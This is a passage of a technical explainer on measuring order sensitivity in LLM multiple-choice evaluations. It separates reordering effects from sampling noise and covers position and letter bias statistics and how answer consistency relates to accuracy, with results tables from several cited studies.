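| Both in the first ordering | 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Both in the second ordering | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.18 |
| One in each ordering | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.42 |

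The average repeat disagreement is 0.33, and reorder disagreement exceeds it by 0.09. The formula gives the same value, since each of the two probabilities differs by 0.3 between the orders and ½ × (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.09.

An evaluator who repeated only the first ordering would compare 0.42 with 0.48 and conclude that reordering makes the answers slightly more stable. Repeating only the second would give a difference of 0.24, far more than 0.09. Both errors arise because the model is less certain under one ordering than the other.

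The minimum design takes four calls per question, two under each of two orderings. Using all four rotations takes eight. The average reorder disagreement over all pairs of rotations equals one minus the consistency rate, or 0.267 in the ten-question table. If the evaluator ran that table's 40 prompts a second time and four answers changed, repeat disagreement would be 0.10, and the remaining 0.167 would be due to the order.

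The same reasoning applies to the flip rate. If the evaluator asks each question four times under every rotation, the expected flip rate across rotations is never below the average flip rate within them. This takes 16 calls per question, so comparing pairs is usually the better choice.

A small difference between reorder and repeat disagreement can come from a modest effect on many questions, so the difference isn't the share of questions affected. If reordering moves a probability of d from one option's content to another's, the difference for that question is d². A shift of 10 percentage points on every question therefore adds only 0.01, the same as a complete change of answer on 1% of questions.

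The derivation also depends on the runs being independent. Some services may store replies and return them when a prompt is repeated, which would make disagreement between repeated runs too low. A reordered prompt would still get a new reply, so the evaluator would wrongly attribute the extra disagreement to the order. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models because of this concern about stored replies.

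### Three closed models

Ok and colleagues ran a repeat test on three closed models, whose weights aren't public. They used 535 questions from five MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, anatomy, college chemistry, computer security and global facts. Each model answered with a single letter under the four rotations, then answered the original order, rotation 0, a second time. They calculated reorder disagreement by comparing rotation 0 with each of the other three rotations and averaging the results. The last column below is their repeat disagreement multiplied by the factor of 1.75 to 2.

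| Model | Repeat disagreement | Reorder disagreement | Flip rate, four rotations | Flip rate expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.036 | 0.030 to 0.034 |
| gpt-6-luna | 0.168 | 0.210 | 0.342 | 0.294 to 0.336 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.109 to 0.124 |

Noise alone could produce nearly all of each model's flip rate. Without the repeated runs, luna would appear to be order-dependent on a third of the questions. The reported flip rate for terra is within the range expected from noise, while sol's exceeds its range by the equivalent of about one question and luna's by about three. These excesses are well within the uncertainty of the repeat disagreement, which has a standard error of 0.016 for luna. The range for luna would start lower if its answers often varied among three or four options.

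Comparing pairs is more informative. Luna's reorder disagreement is 0.042 higher than its repeat disagreement, and the 95% interval for the difference excludes 0. The intervals for sol and terra include 0. Ok and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the flip rates is due to reordering, so they don't compare these models with the open-weight ones.

They repeated only rotation 0, so their difference isn't quite the one in the derivation. It equals half the squared distance plus a second term, which is half the repeat disagreement in the other rotations minus half the repeat disagreement in rotation 0. The second term can be positive or negative.

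If the order had no effect on luna, its answers would be expected to disagree as often when a question was repeated as when its options were reordered, whichever rotation was repeated. The difference is therefore evidence that order matters for luna, but 0.042 may overstate or understate how much. It would be too high if, for instance, luna had been trained on the questions in their original order and was more certain of its answers in that order.

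Order could still affect sol's and terra's answers, even though neither model showed a clear difference. The second term could have cancelled a real effect, and small effects are hard to detect with 535 questions. Sol changed its answer on only about nine of them when asked again. Its low reorder disagreement does show that few of its answers change between two runs, whatever the cause.

Ok and colleagues made five calls per question. Three more per question, or 1,605 more per model, would have repeated the other rotations and removed the second term.

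### Cases where repeats explain less

Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, tested Jev, a commercial system that chooses from a list of labels and returns a probability for each. The test used 90 short texts from three datasets, with 50 to 150 labels to choose from. Joy compared Jev's answers in the main label order with its answers in four other orders and in two identical repeats.

| Dataset | Labels | Changed after reordering | Changed after an identical repeat |
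|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 50 | 20.0% | 1 of 60 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 5.8% | 0 of 60 |
| MASSIVE | 60 | 5.8% | 0 of 60 |

Random variation between runs accounts for very little of the change in Joy's test. Over the three datasets, 38 of 360 reordered requests changed the label, compared with 1 of 180 repeated ones. Each dataset contributed only 30 examples, but the gap is wide. In *JEV versus LLMs*, too, swapping two statements changed the winner far more often than repeating the request did. Unlike in the usual reordering, each label in Joy's test kept its identifier when it moved, so the changes can't come from attaching a new letter to the same content.

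Joy also had Jev choose in two stages, first rating broad categories and then the labels within each one. This takes 7 to 19 requests per example, and small variations in any of them can change the final label. With this method, identical repeats changed 3.3% of the labels on TREC and 8.3% on each of the other two datasets, while reordering changed 17.5%, 19.2% and 14.2%. Repeating only the direct question would have greatly underestimated the noise in the two-stage method, so a repeat test has to cover the whole procedure.

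In the same study, reordering changed 62% to 77% of the labels chosen by Laya, the small decision model from the previous sections. Joy didn't repeat Laya's requests, so the study didn't test how many of these changes were random. Random variation probably caused few of them, because Laya ran on a local machine and returned probabilities without sampling.

The share of changes that noise explains can also vary widely between models on the same task. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares repeats of a prompt with equivalent prompts, on a logical task about which things are in front of or behind others. The comparison has the same structure as a test of option order, although the paper doesn't reorder options.

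| Model | Disagreement between identical prompts | Disagreement between equivalent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.4% | 27.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 42.7% |

For all four models, answers to equivalent prompts disagree more often than answers to identical prompts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, answers to identical prompts disagree less than a third as often as answers to equivalent ones, but for GPT-5 mini they disagree three quarters as often. As in the test by Ok and colleagues, only the original prompt was repeated. According to the paper, the gap therefore doesn't isolate the effect of presentation, because a model's uncertainty can differ between presentations. Repeating the equivalent prompts as well would solve this.

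GPT-4.1 mini's repeat disagreement of 16.4% is above the 10% that would be needed to explain its whole 20% flip rate in Hanna and Feng's test. The tasks differ and the temperatures may too, so this doesn't show that the 20% is noise. But it is a reason to measure repeat disagreement even for a well-known model at a supposedly deterministic setting.

### Testing a single question

Two runs per ordering are enough for averages over a benchmark, but finding out whether order affects one particular question takes many more. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses a suitable method, although it tests changes to medical case descriptions rather than option order. It draws ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the altered one at temperature 0.7. If the alteration has no effect, it doesn't matter which answers came from which prompt. The method therefore shuffles the 20 answers between the two groups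 many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question ten times under each of two orderings. It answers "heat" all ten times under the first, but five times under the second, where the other five answers are "light". Randomly reassigning the 20 answers to the two orderings produces a difference at least this large only 3.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With four "light" answers instead of five, this rises to 8.7%, which is inconclusive. Even 20 calls can therefore fail to detect an order effect that lowers the chance of "heat" from 100% to 60%.

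*Compared to What?* treats sampling noise as a weaker baseline than harmless paraphrasing, which shows how often answers change after any small edit to the prompt. If reordering the options changes more answers than rerunning the same prompt, but no more than paraphrasing it, the model may be sensitive to prompt changes in general and not especially to order. Nalbandyan and colleagues test option order, paraphrasing with ten differently worded prompts, and sampling noise with five random seeds.

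### What greedy decoding settles

Evaluators with access to a model's probabilities can skip the repeat test by always taking the most probable letter, as Ok and colleagues did for their 41 open-weight checkpoints. This assumes that a second run would give the same answer. The assumption is reasonable for models that researchers run on their own machines, and they could test it with little compute by repeating a few hundred of the prompts. For a commercial service, setting the temperature to 0 is not enough to justify the assumption.

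Greedy decoding makes the changes reproducible, but it also alters what the evaluator measures, because only the most probable option counts:

| Probability of the right answer in two orderings | Greedy answers | Reorder minus repeat disagreement when sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | Differ every time | 0.0004 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | Agree every time | 0.16 |

The table assumes that one wrong answer gets the remaining probability. In the first row, reordering the options barely changes the probabilities, but that is enough to change the greedy answer. In the second row, the probabilities change a lot and the greedy answer stays the same. A greedy flip rate is the right measure for an application that always takes the most probable answer. The difference between reorder and repeat disagreement is more relevant for an application that samples its answers.

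On the radiator question, sampling from Phi-3-mini's probabilities at temperature 1 would give "electrical" or "heat" under rotation 1 and "solar" or "heat" under rotation 2. Two runs with the same rotation would disagree with probability 0.49, and two runs with different rotations would disagree with probability 0.81, so changing the order adds about 0.31. Under greedy decoding, the first probability is 0 and the second is 1.

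Even when reordering the options changes the model's answers in exactly the same way on every run, some changes can be toward a given letter and others away from it, so they can cancel out in a count of the letters chosen.

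## Do the changed answers favour particular positions or letters?

Across the 40 answers in the ten-question table, the model chooses A 15 times, B 11 times, C 8 times and D 6 times. Each correct option appears once at each letter over the four rotations, so a model that always answered correctly would choose each letter ten times. The surplus of As looks like a preference for the top of the list, but 40 answers is a small sample, and some of the extra As come from a single question.

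### Position shares and the pooled SD

A position share is the share of all answers that fall on one position. In the ten-question table, the four position shares are 0.375, 0.275, 0.20 and 0.15, and the letters A to D have the same shares.

Ok and colleagues summarise the shares by their standard deviation, the pooled SD. If f(r) is the share at position r, then

pooled SD = √( Σ (f(r) − 1/K)² / K ),

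where Σ means the sum over the K positions. The pooled SD is 0 when the answers fall evenly on all positions. In the ten-question table the shares differ from 0.25 by 0.125, 0.025, −0.05 and −0.10, which gives a pooled SD of 0.085.

A model that always picks the same letter has the highest possible value, √(K − 1)/K for K options. This maximum is 0.50 for two options, 0.433 for four and 0.30 for ten, so an evaluator comparing benchmarks with different numbers of options should first divide each value by its maximum. The result, called Cramér's V, runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.20 for the ten-question table.

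### Scores from a benchmark's original order

A benchmark run normally asks each question once, in the original order, so the share of answers at each position also depends on where the correct answers are. In the version of ARC-Challenge (the harder counterpart of ARC-Easy) that Wei and colleagues used, the correct option is at A on 22.6% of the questions, at B and C on 26.5% each, and at D on 24.4%. A model that was always right would have a pooled SD of 0.016 without preferring any letter. PaLM 2 chose A 18.3% of the time, which is 6.7 points below an even share but only 4.3 points below the share of correct answers at A. The choice of baseline hardly matters when the preference is strong, as with LLaMA-2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023 that chose A 57.4% of the time and never chose D.

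Zheng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring accuracy instead of counts. For each letter, they take the questions whose correct option has that letter and compute the share the model answers correctly, called the letter's recall. RStd is the standard deviation of the K recalls. A model that is always right has a recall of 1 at every letter and an RStd of 0, even if the benchmark places its correct answers unevenly.

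But in the original order, each recall comes from a different group of questions. If the questions with the correct answer at D are easier than the rest, D has a higher recall even for a model with no preference. Zheng and colleagues therefore state the premise that correct answers are placed at random, and Wang and colleagues added their entropy measure because RStd depends on it. The ten-question table shows how far a small benchmark can mislead:

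| Letter of the correct option | Recall in the original order | Accuracy with every correct option at this letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 = 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B | 2 of 3 = 0.67 | 0.80 |
| C | 1 of 2 = 0.50 | 0.70 |
| D | 2 of 2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.217 | 0.148 |

The model does worst when the correct option is at D. In the original order it appears to do as well at D as at A, because the two questions with the correct answer at D, 4 and 5, are ones it gets right under every rotation. The accuracies in the last column avoid this problem because they use all ten questions at every letter, each in the rotation that puts its correct option there. Ok and colleagues call the standard deviation of these accuracies the balanced RStd.

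This chance effect matters less on a large benchmark. When Zheng and colleagues shuffled the options at random, RStd did not obviously change. In their tests on MMLU, GPT-3.5 scored 65.3%, 68.5%, 74.2% and 60.9% when every correct answer was moved to A, B, C and D in turn. The standard deviation of these figures is 4.8 points, not far from the RStd of 5.5 points in the original order. With only 500 questions, however, a model that gets 70% right and has no preference would have an RStd of about 3.5 points by chance.

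### Only changed answers make the shares uneven

Ok and colleagues proved that, over any balanced set of orderings, the pooled SD equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The positional skew is the same SD computed only on the questions whose answer changes.

In a balanced set of orderings, each option's content appears at every position equally often. If the model chooses the same content for a question every time, each of the K positions therefore receives 1/K of its answers to that question, whether the content is right or wrong.

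Now let F be the flip rate, and let g(r) be the share of the changed questions' answers that fall on position r. Every question has the same number of answers, so the overall share is a weighted average of the two groups:

f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

At every position, the deviation from an even share is therefore F times the deviation among the changed questions alone. A standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the deviations it summarises, so

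pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew.

In the ten-question table the answers divide as follows:

| Questions | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 (answer never changes) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 to 10 together | 9 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| All ten | 15 | 11 | 8 | 6 |

The 16 answers to questions 7 to 10 are split across the four positions in shares of 0.5625, 0.3125, 0.125 and 0, so the positional skew is 0.212. Multiplying this by the flip rate of 0.40 again gives the pooled SD of 0.085. The model chooses the same wrong answer to question 6 in every order, so its answers to that question are spread across the positions as evenly as its answers to the five questions it gets right.

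The identity is pure arithmetic. It assumes nothing about why a model changes its answers, and neither factor requires an answer key.

Similarly, the balanced RStd is the flip rate multiplied by the standard deviation of the changed questions' accuracies across the letters. Only changed questions can make the accuracies differ, because a question that the model always gets right adds the same amount at every letter and a stable-wrong question adds nothing. In the ten-question table, the flip rate is 0.40 and the changed questions' accuracies are 1.00, 0.75, 0.50 and 0 from A to D. Their standard deviation is 0.370, so the balanced RStd is 0.40 × 0.370 = 0.148.

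The second factor differs from the positional skew because it depends on which answers are correct. In an example from Ok and colleagues, the model chooses contents 0, 1, 0 and 1 under the four rotations of a question, which correspond to the letters A, C, C and A. If content 0 is correct, the model is right when the correct option is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D. If content 2 is correct, the model is wrong every time, and a statistic based on accuracy does not reflect the preference for A and C at all. Such cases don't dominate in practice, as the two second factors had a rank correlation of 0.92 across the models and benchmarks tested.

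### The same score from different behaviour

Because the pooled SD is a product, very different models can have the same value. Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions under the four rotations. Model F changes its answer on ten questions, and on those it picks A every time. Model M changes its answer on 40 questions. On 30 of them, it departs from its usual content in one rotation and picks the option at A instead. This happens equally often when the usual content is at B, C or D. On the other ten, it also departs once, but the switches from B to C and from C to B cancel out.

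| | Model F | Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on A, B, C, D | 130, 90, 90, 90 | 130, 90, 90, 90 |
| Flip rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Positional skew | 0.433 | 0.108 |
| Pooled SD | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The two models choose every letter equally often, so no statistic based on the position shares alone could distinguish them. Ok and colleagues found a real pair of this kind. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA and Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, have almost the same pooled SD but opposite combinations of the two factors. Presumably the large model changes few answers but with a strong lean, while the small model changes many with a mild lean.

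Both factors also depend on how many orderings the evaluator tests. More orderings raise the flip rate but leave the position shares about the same on average, because a share is an average over answers, so the positional skew must fall. Ok and colleagues measured mean flip rates of 0.377 over the four rotations and 0.472 over all 24 orderings. If the pooled SD were the same in both cases, the skew would be 20% lower over all 24. A skew from four orderings is therefore not comparable with one from 24, even for the same model.

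### When the set of orderings isn't balanced

The first step of the proof fails unless each option's content appears equally often at every position. Suppose the evaluator had run only rotations 0 and 1 of the ten-question table. The model chooses different content only on question 7, so the flip rate is 0.10. It answers A to that question both times, which gives a skew of 0.433, and the flip rate times the skew is 0.043. But the letters A to D receive 7, 5, 4 and 4 of the 20 answers, so the pooled SD is 0.061.

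The difference comes from the nine other questions. Their 18 answers include 5 As, 5 Bs, 4 Cs and 4 Ds, where an even spread would be 4.5 of each. The evaluator can compute this imbalance from the chosen contents and the list of orderings, without an answer key. To correct the pooled SD, Ok and colleagues subtract the imbalance before taking the standard deviation. Here the corrected counts are 6.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 4.5, and their pooled SD is 0.043, as it should be.

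In real data, with four random orderings per question, the uncorrected pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth, and by two thirds in the worst case. Balancing only the correct option's position, as Nalbandyan and colleagues do, reduced the typical error to 7% but did not remove it, because a stable-wrong answer can still appear under some letters more often than others. After the correction, the identity held for every random set.

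### Is the preference larger than chance?

Even a model with no preference will rarely choose every letter equally often, so the usual check is a chi-square test. It sums (observed count − expected count)² / expected count over the positions and compares the total with what independent answers would produce.

Zheng and colleagues ran such a test on 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct for 250 of them. Llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. GPT-3.5 chose A 22.5% of the time, B 25.6%, C 32.3% and D 19.6%. For both models, the probability of a distribution this uneven arising by chance was far below 1 in 10,000. These shares are averages over ten runs, but 1,000 single answers with the same shares would support the same conclusion.

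When every question contributes several answers, the ordinary chi-square test can err in either direction. For all 40 answers in the ten-question table, the chi-square value is 4.6, and chance would produce a value at least this large 20% of the time. This test is too insensitive, because 24 of the answers belong to questions whose answer never changes, and those 24 are bound to be spread evenly across the letters. For the 16 answers to questions 7 to 10 alone, the value is 11.5 and the probability falls to 0.9%. That probability is too low, because the test treats the four As on question 7 as independent evidence.

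A better test keeps each question's answers together. It randomly reassigns the letters A to D separately for each of questions 7 to 10, so the four identical answers to question 7 all move to the same letter. If the model has no preference shared across questions, the real letters should be no more uneven than the reassigned ones. Of all possible reassignments, 4.5% give a positional skew of at least 0.212. With only four questions, this is modest evidence for a preference.

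The error doesn't disappear on larger benchmarks. Suppose a model picks one letter at random for each of 100 questions and gives that letter under all four rotations. It favours no letter overall, yet the ordinary chi-square test on its 400 answers would reject an even distribution of letters at the 5% level in 58% of such experiments. At worst, counting m answers per question as independent makes the chi-square value m times too large.

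The problem affects *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026), which asked six open-weight language models to rate texts by choosing one of five scores, each listed with a description. The ten orderings were the five rotations of the list and of its reverse, so each score appeared twice in each position. On the two data sets with human ratings, 11 of the 12 chi-square values exceeded the 5% threshold of 9.49. The size of the values implies that each item's ten answers were counted separately.

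Dividing every value by ten, the worst case, leaves eight of the 11 above the threshold, including 39.5 and 169.2 for Gemma-3-27B, so this objection undermines only the weaker preferences. Those eight values may still be somewhat too high, because the items also overlap. One data set has 96 stories, each rated on six criteria. For a separate experiment on the order of the criteria, Xu and colleagues used a Friedman test, which makes comparisons within each story or article and so avoids treating repeated ratings as independent evidence.

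Ok and colleagues use a deliberately conservative test. It counts all answers to a question as one unit and relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded values is likely to be from its expected value. In the simplest form of such a test, with 500 four-option questions, a position's share must differ from 25% by about 7 percentage points before the test rejects an even split at the 5% level. The threshold is 11 points for the 219 questions in their version of TruthfulQA and less than 2 points for the 10,042 in HellaSwag. They also made the test stricter to allow for the 446 model-benchmark pairs.

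The test still rejects an even spread in nearly two fifths of those pairs. The share with a real preference is probably higher, because a test this strict will miss many mild preferences, especially on the smaller benchmarks.

The test found no positional preference in the three closed models from the previous section. With 535 questions, it was unlikely to detect a mild one, but the skews are still informative. If each changed question has a single deviating answer and these deviations have no common direction, the typical skew for n changed questions is 1/(4√(2n)).

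| Model | Changed questions | Positional skew | Typical skew without a common direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 19 | 0.019 | 0.041 |
| gpt-6-luna | 183 | 0.011 | 0.013 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 62 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

All three skews are no larger than about what we would expect if the changes favoured no position or letter. This agrees with the finding that random variation could account for nearly all of these models' flip rates. The formula also implies that when a model rarely changes its answers, a few changed questions can produce a sizeable skew by chance.

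### Preferences that cancel

A small skew doesn't prove that the changes are random. Suppose a model always answers A on 25 questions, B on another 25, C on another 25 and D on the last 25. Its choice depends entirely on position, and its answer to every question changes with the order of the options. But the position shares are even, so the positional skew and the pooled SD are both 0. Phi-3-mini's four As on the radiator question could be part of such a pattern, and the pooled shares would not reveal it if, for example, the model gave four Ds on the next question.

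One remedy is to compute the standard deviation for each question and then average over questions. For the model just described, this gives 0.433, the maximum. For the ten-question table it gives 0.104, against a pooled SD of 0.085. The average can't be lower than the pooled SD, and the gap between them measures how much the questions' separate imbalances cancel. In the ten-question table they cancel very little, because questions 7 to 10 all lean towards the top of the list.

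But this average doesn't separate preferences from random slips, since a single deviating answer among four gives a question a standard deviation of 0.177 in either case. The consistency rate helps with extreme cases, because answers that stay on one letter agree on content less often across the rotations than random guesses do. To check a particular question, the evaluator can repeat the same orderings if the model sampled its answers, and see whether the same letters come back. Greedy decoding would produce the same letters anyway, so the evaluator then needs new orderings, such as those in the Williams design, to see whether the answers favour the same letter again.

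There is good evidence that many models' changed answers lean towards letters that the same model favours on other questions. Ok and colleagues estimated each model's letter preference from its probabilities on 5% of the questions and compared it with the changed answers on the other 95%. They measured the match with a cosine, which is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The median was 0.87 for four-option benchmarks, and −0.10 when they assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters.

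Zheng and colleagues found that such preferences carry over moderately between benchmarks. Llama-30B favoured A and B on all of them, and GPT-3.5 favoured B and C. The preferences can also change with the prompt. Llama-30B avoided C without worked examples but favoured it when given five. Models from the same family, trained on the same data, did not share a pattern.

### Is it the letter or the position?

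When the options move under fixed letters, a preference for A and a preference for the first place look the same. In 2024 Wei and colleagues separated them with the three reversals described earlier. The clearest results come from Winogrande, a set of sentences with a gap and two candidates to fill it. With only two options, each simple way of answering has its own signature:

| Way of answering | Letters reversed | List reversed with its letters | Contents reversed under fixed letters |
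|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same content | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always the same position | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always the same letter | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Uniform guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4.27% | 96.57% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 88.67% | 3.84% | 99.56% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 96.30% | 20.08% | 100% |

The percentages are fluctuation rates. The three LLaMA models have almost identical rates in the last column, but the other two columns show that the 7B model chose by position, the 13B model by letter, and the 70B model mostly by letter. LLaMA-2-7B changed its answer on 100% of the questions, where guessing would give 50%, which means that it chose the same place in the list every time, regardless of the text of the options.

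With two options, a model that always changes its answer is right exactly once per question, so its accuracy over the two orders must average 50%, but the reported average for LLaMA-2-7B is 46.7%. Some replies probably named neither option, and Wei and colleagues may have left those questions out of the fluctuation rate. That would not affect the contrast between the models.

Results for the stronger models of the time were less extreme. Wei and colleagues tested PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 on six benchmarks each. In every case except PaLM 2 on Winogrande, 17 of the 18, reversing the list with its letters changed more answers than reversing the letters alone. They concluded that these models were more sensitive to order than to letters.

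Zheng and colleagues had reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that the letters were the main cause of the preference and position played a smaller and less regular part. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 points with the normal letters and still 5.1 when they shuffled the letters, so that B could label an option at any position. When they removed the letters and asked the model to write out its chosen option, RStd fell to 1.0. Chance alone would give about 0.7 on a benchmark of MMLU's size.

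The two results are compatible because they concern different factors. A fluctuation rate counts changes in any direction, whereas RStd measures only a bias shared across many questions. When Wei and colleagues reversed the options together with their letters on MMLU, 31.0% of GPT-3.5's answers changed. If most of these changes had no common direction, removing the letters could leave RStd near 0 even though order still affected many answers. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups used different versions of GPT-3.5 and different prompts. Unusual letter orders may also disturb a model by themselves, since shuffling the letters lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU from 67.2% to 63.9%.

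Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, two of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested, still had a pronounced preference for certain positions after the option letters were removed. Some more recent models also prefer certain positions. In the grading test by Xu and colleagues, each score moved together with its description, so the labels could not cause a preference for a position. An even split would give each position 20%, but on a set of article summaries Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B instead favoured the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20% on both.

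## What does a model's consistency say about its accuracy?

A model that is always right is perfectly consistent, but so is one that gives the same wrong answers every time. Measuring consistency doesn't require an answer key, so it would be useful to know how well consistency indicates accuracy.

### The limit that accuracy puts on the flip rate

Suppose a model answers N questions under the K rotations and has accuracy A over all NK answers. It then gives NK(1 − A) wrong answers. Every question whose answer changes uses up at least one of these, because the model can't be right with two different contents. The number of changed questions therefore can't exceed NK(1 − A), and dividing by N gives

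flip rate ≤ K(1 − A), or 1 if that is smaller.

Ok and colleagues call this limit the flip cap. It depends strongly on the number of options:

| Accuracy | Highest possible flip rate, 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Accuracy limits the flip rate only when accuracy is above 0.75 with four options, or above 0.90 with ten. If the evaluator tests m orderings instead of K, m replaces K in the formula, so testing more orderings loosens the limit.

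The ten-question table has 11 wrong answers, enough for the model's answer to change on all ten questions. It changes on only four, because four of the wrong answers are on question 6 and three are on question 7.

Rearranged, the limit also gives an upper limit on accuracy without an answer key. A flip rate of 0.40 over four rotations means accuracy is at most 1 − 0.40/4 = 0.90. The modal share gives a tighter limit. At most one content per question is right, so the number of right answers to a question can't exceed the number of answers with its most frequent content, and accuracy can't exceed the modal share. In the ten-question table, the modal share is 0.825 and the true accuracy is 0.725.

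The model could be wrong every time on nine of the ten questions. It must be right once on question 7, where it chooses each of the four contents once. Without the answer key, the 40 answers are compatible with any accuracy from 0.025 (1/40) to 0.825 (33/40).

### How closely the two go together

Models that change fewer answers are usually more accurate. Across the 446 model-benchmark pairs in Ok and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy is −0.95, where −1 would mean the two rankings are exact opposites. Positional skew is much more weakly correlated with accuracy, at −0.33.

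Some of this could come from the limit itself, since an accurate model has little room to change its answers. To find out how much, Ok and colleagues divided each flip rate by its limit, which gives the share of the available room that the changes take up. They then shuffled these shares at random among pairs with the same number of options and examined the resulting correlations. Any correlation that remains after the shuffling comes from the limit alone.

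| Model-benchmark pairs | Observed correlation | Range expected from the limit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | −0.74 | −0.83 to −0.69 |
| Four options, accuracy above 0.75 | −0.94 | −0.96 to −0.94 |
| Four options, accuracy up to 0.75 | −0.88 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| Ten options | −0.98 | −0.45 to 0.44 |

The limit can explain the whole association on two-option tasks and on four-option tasks where the model does well. It can't explain the association on four-option tasks with accuracy up to 0.75, or on ten-option tasks, where the limit restricts nothing and the association is still very strong.

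Even in the first two rows, the association isn't mathematically necessary. Accuracy only limits how high the flip rate can be, so a model with 60% accuracy on two-option questions could have any flip rate from 0 to 0.80. The correlation appears because, among the models tested, the flip rate as a fraction of its maximum doesn't depend much on accuracy. A model that mostly repeated its mistakes would have a much smaller fraction, and its flip rate would suggest a higher accuracy than it has.

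Another concern is that both figures come from the same answers. Ok and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on data that the flip rate didn't use:

- They split each benchmark into five parts and compared the accuracy on one part with the flip rate on the other four. The correlation was −0.94.
- They took the six benchmarks that every model had answered and compared the flip rate on one with the average accuracy on the other five. The correlation was −0.89, averaged over the six.
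- For the models tested in all 24 orderings, they compared the flip rate over the rotations with the accuracy over the other 20 orderings. The correlation was −0.98.

The comparison between benchmarks is the most demanding, because a mixture of easy and hard benchmarks can't strengthen the correlation. If flip rate and accuracy both had roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of −0.89 would mean that the model with the lower flip rate was the less accurate one in about one pair in seven. The 41 models varied widely in size, and most of the wrongly ranked pairs would be close in accuracy. Errors would be more common among similarly strong models.

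### Why less accurate models change more answers

The most likely explanation is uncertainty. If two options have nearly the same probability, a small effect of the order can change which one the model picks, and the model is also more likely to be wrong. The small gap between the two leading options on changed questions, mentioned earlier, supports this. But the gap would also be small on these questions if it only indicated that a question was hard, so Ok and colleagues also looked only at questions that a model got wrong under every ordering. They compared questions where the model switched between wrong options with questions where it kept the same one. In 76% of pairs with one question of each kind, the gap was smaller on the question where the model switched.

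They also checked the effect of using the original order twice, to measure the gap and to decide whether the answer changed. When they ignored the original answer and asked only whether the other answers disagreed with each other, the gap still identified the changing question 82% of the time. This fell to 63% when the original answer was wrong, which is when an evaluator would most need the gap to be reliable.

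Questions with a stable but wrong answer are also harder to distinguish from questions whose answer changes. A question whose answer changes has a smaller gap than one with a stable, correct answer 88% of the time, but a smaller gap than one with a stable, wrong answer only 70% of the time. These are all associations, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether the uncertainty causes the changes.

### Nine models under three kinds of variation

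Nalbandyan and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, with 7 to 405 billion parameters, using written replies instead of letter probabilities. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions), AGIEval (2,340 questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT) and MATH (5,000 competition problems without answer options). The models saw no worked examples and could write up to 1,024 tokens before naming an answer.

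Each model answered the questions with ten differently worded prompts, and then with five random seeds at temperature 0.7. For the multiple-choice questions there was also a test of option order, with ten orderings for MMLU-Pro and four for AGIEval. These are the results on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy is the average over the ten orderings:

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency rate, ten orderings | Consistency rate, five seeds |
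|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 73.1% | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 67.0% | 76.6% | 74.8% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 66.4% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 64.0% | 76.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 57.5% | 76.1% | 79.8% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 52.0% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.2% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 44.4% | 65.9% | 92.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 40.8% | 58.6% | 47.2% |

Models rank nearly the same by consistency across option orderings as they do by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But models with similar consistency can differ in accuracy. Llama-3.1 70B and Llama-3 70B both have a consistency rate of about 76%, yet Nalbandyan and colleagues report accuracies that differ by 9.6 points. On AGIEval, Llama-3 70B is more consistent than Llama-3.1 70B (84.1% against 82.5%) but less accurate (70.3% against 73.6%).

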